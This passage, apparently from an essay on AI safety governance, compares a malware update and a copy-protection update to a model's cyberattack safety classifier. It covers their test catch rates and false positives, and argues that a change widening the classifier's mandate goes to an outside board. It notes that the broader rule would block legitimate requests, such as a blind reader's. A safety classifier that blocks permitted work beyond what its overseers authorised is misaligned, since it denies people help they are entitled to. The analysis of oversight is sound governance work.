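| Test requests caught | 93 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Legitimate requests newly blocked | 3 of 10,000 | 1 of 10,000 |
| Harm | The same | Lost sales |
| Protected interest | The same | Authors and publishers |
| Conduct | The same kind of attack, by a new route | Altering a file on one's own computer |
| Action | Fallback to a weaker model | Fallback to a weaker model |
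| Next step | Release under the January plan | Refer to the board |

The copy-protection update does better on both tests. Its false-positive figure is low partly because staff collected the test requests with cyberattacks in mind, so hardly any mention e-books. A reviewer who adapted the eight nuclear criteria to this classifier would find no reason to stop either update, because neither makes a successful cyberattack more likely or more damaging, creates a new way for the classifier to miss one, or changes the method of testing.

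The second step distinguishes the two updates. The malware update doesn't change the mandate, so staff can finish the tests and release it the same day. The copy-protection update changes three of the mandate's four parts, and the classifier had no authority to block the 98 requests it catches. One might come from a blind woman who wants to break a novel's copy protection so her computer can read it aloud, which American law allows in some circumstances.

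The engineer could reply that the classifier was always meant to stop people from defeating security measures, but the developer never authorised that wording. It would cover both updates, and also a man trying to get into his own laptop after forgetting the password. Part of her proposal does belong in the original mandate, because breaking into a film company's server to copy a film is an attack on somebody else's computer, whatever the motive. Staff can separate that part and release it under the January plan if it passes the tests.

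The rest goes to the board, which may have good reasons to approve it. Publishers lose money to piracy, and they might sue a developer whose model writes the tools. The developer also benefits from avoiding a lawsuit, so an outsider should hold the veto. The board would have to consider what to do about blind readers and libraries. It should also consider a separate copyright safeguard, because a user who asks about an e-book and gets a warning about cyberattacks won't know what to appeal.

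If the board approves the larger job, it announces the decision, writes it into the baseline and authorises a plan for keeping the rule up to date. When somebody finds a new way to strip an e-book in June, staff can block it that afternoon, as they did with the malware in March.
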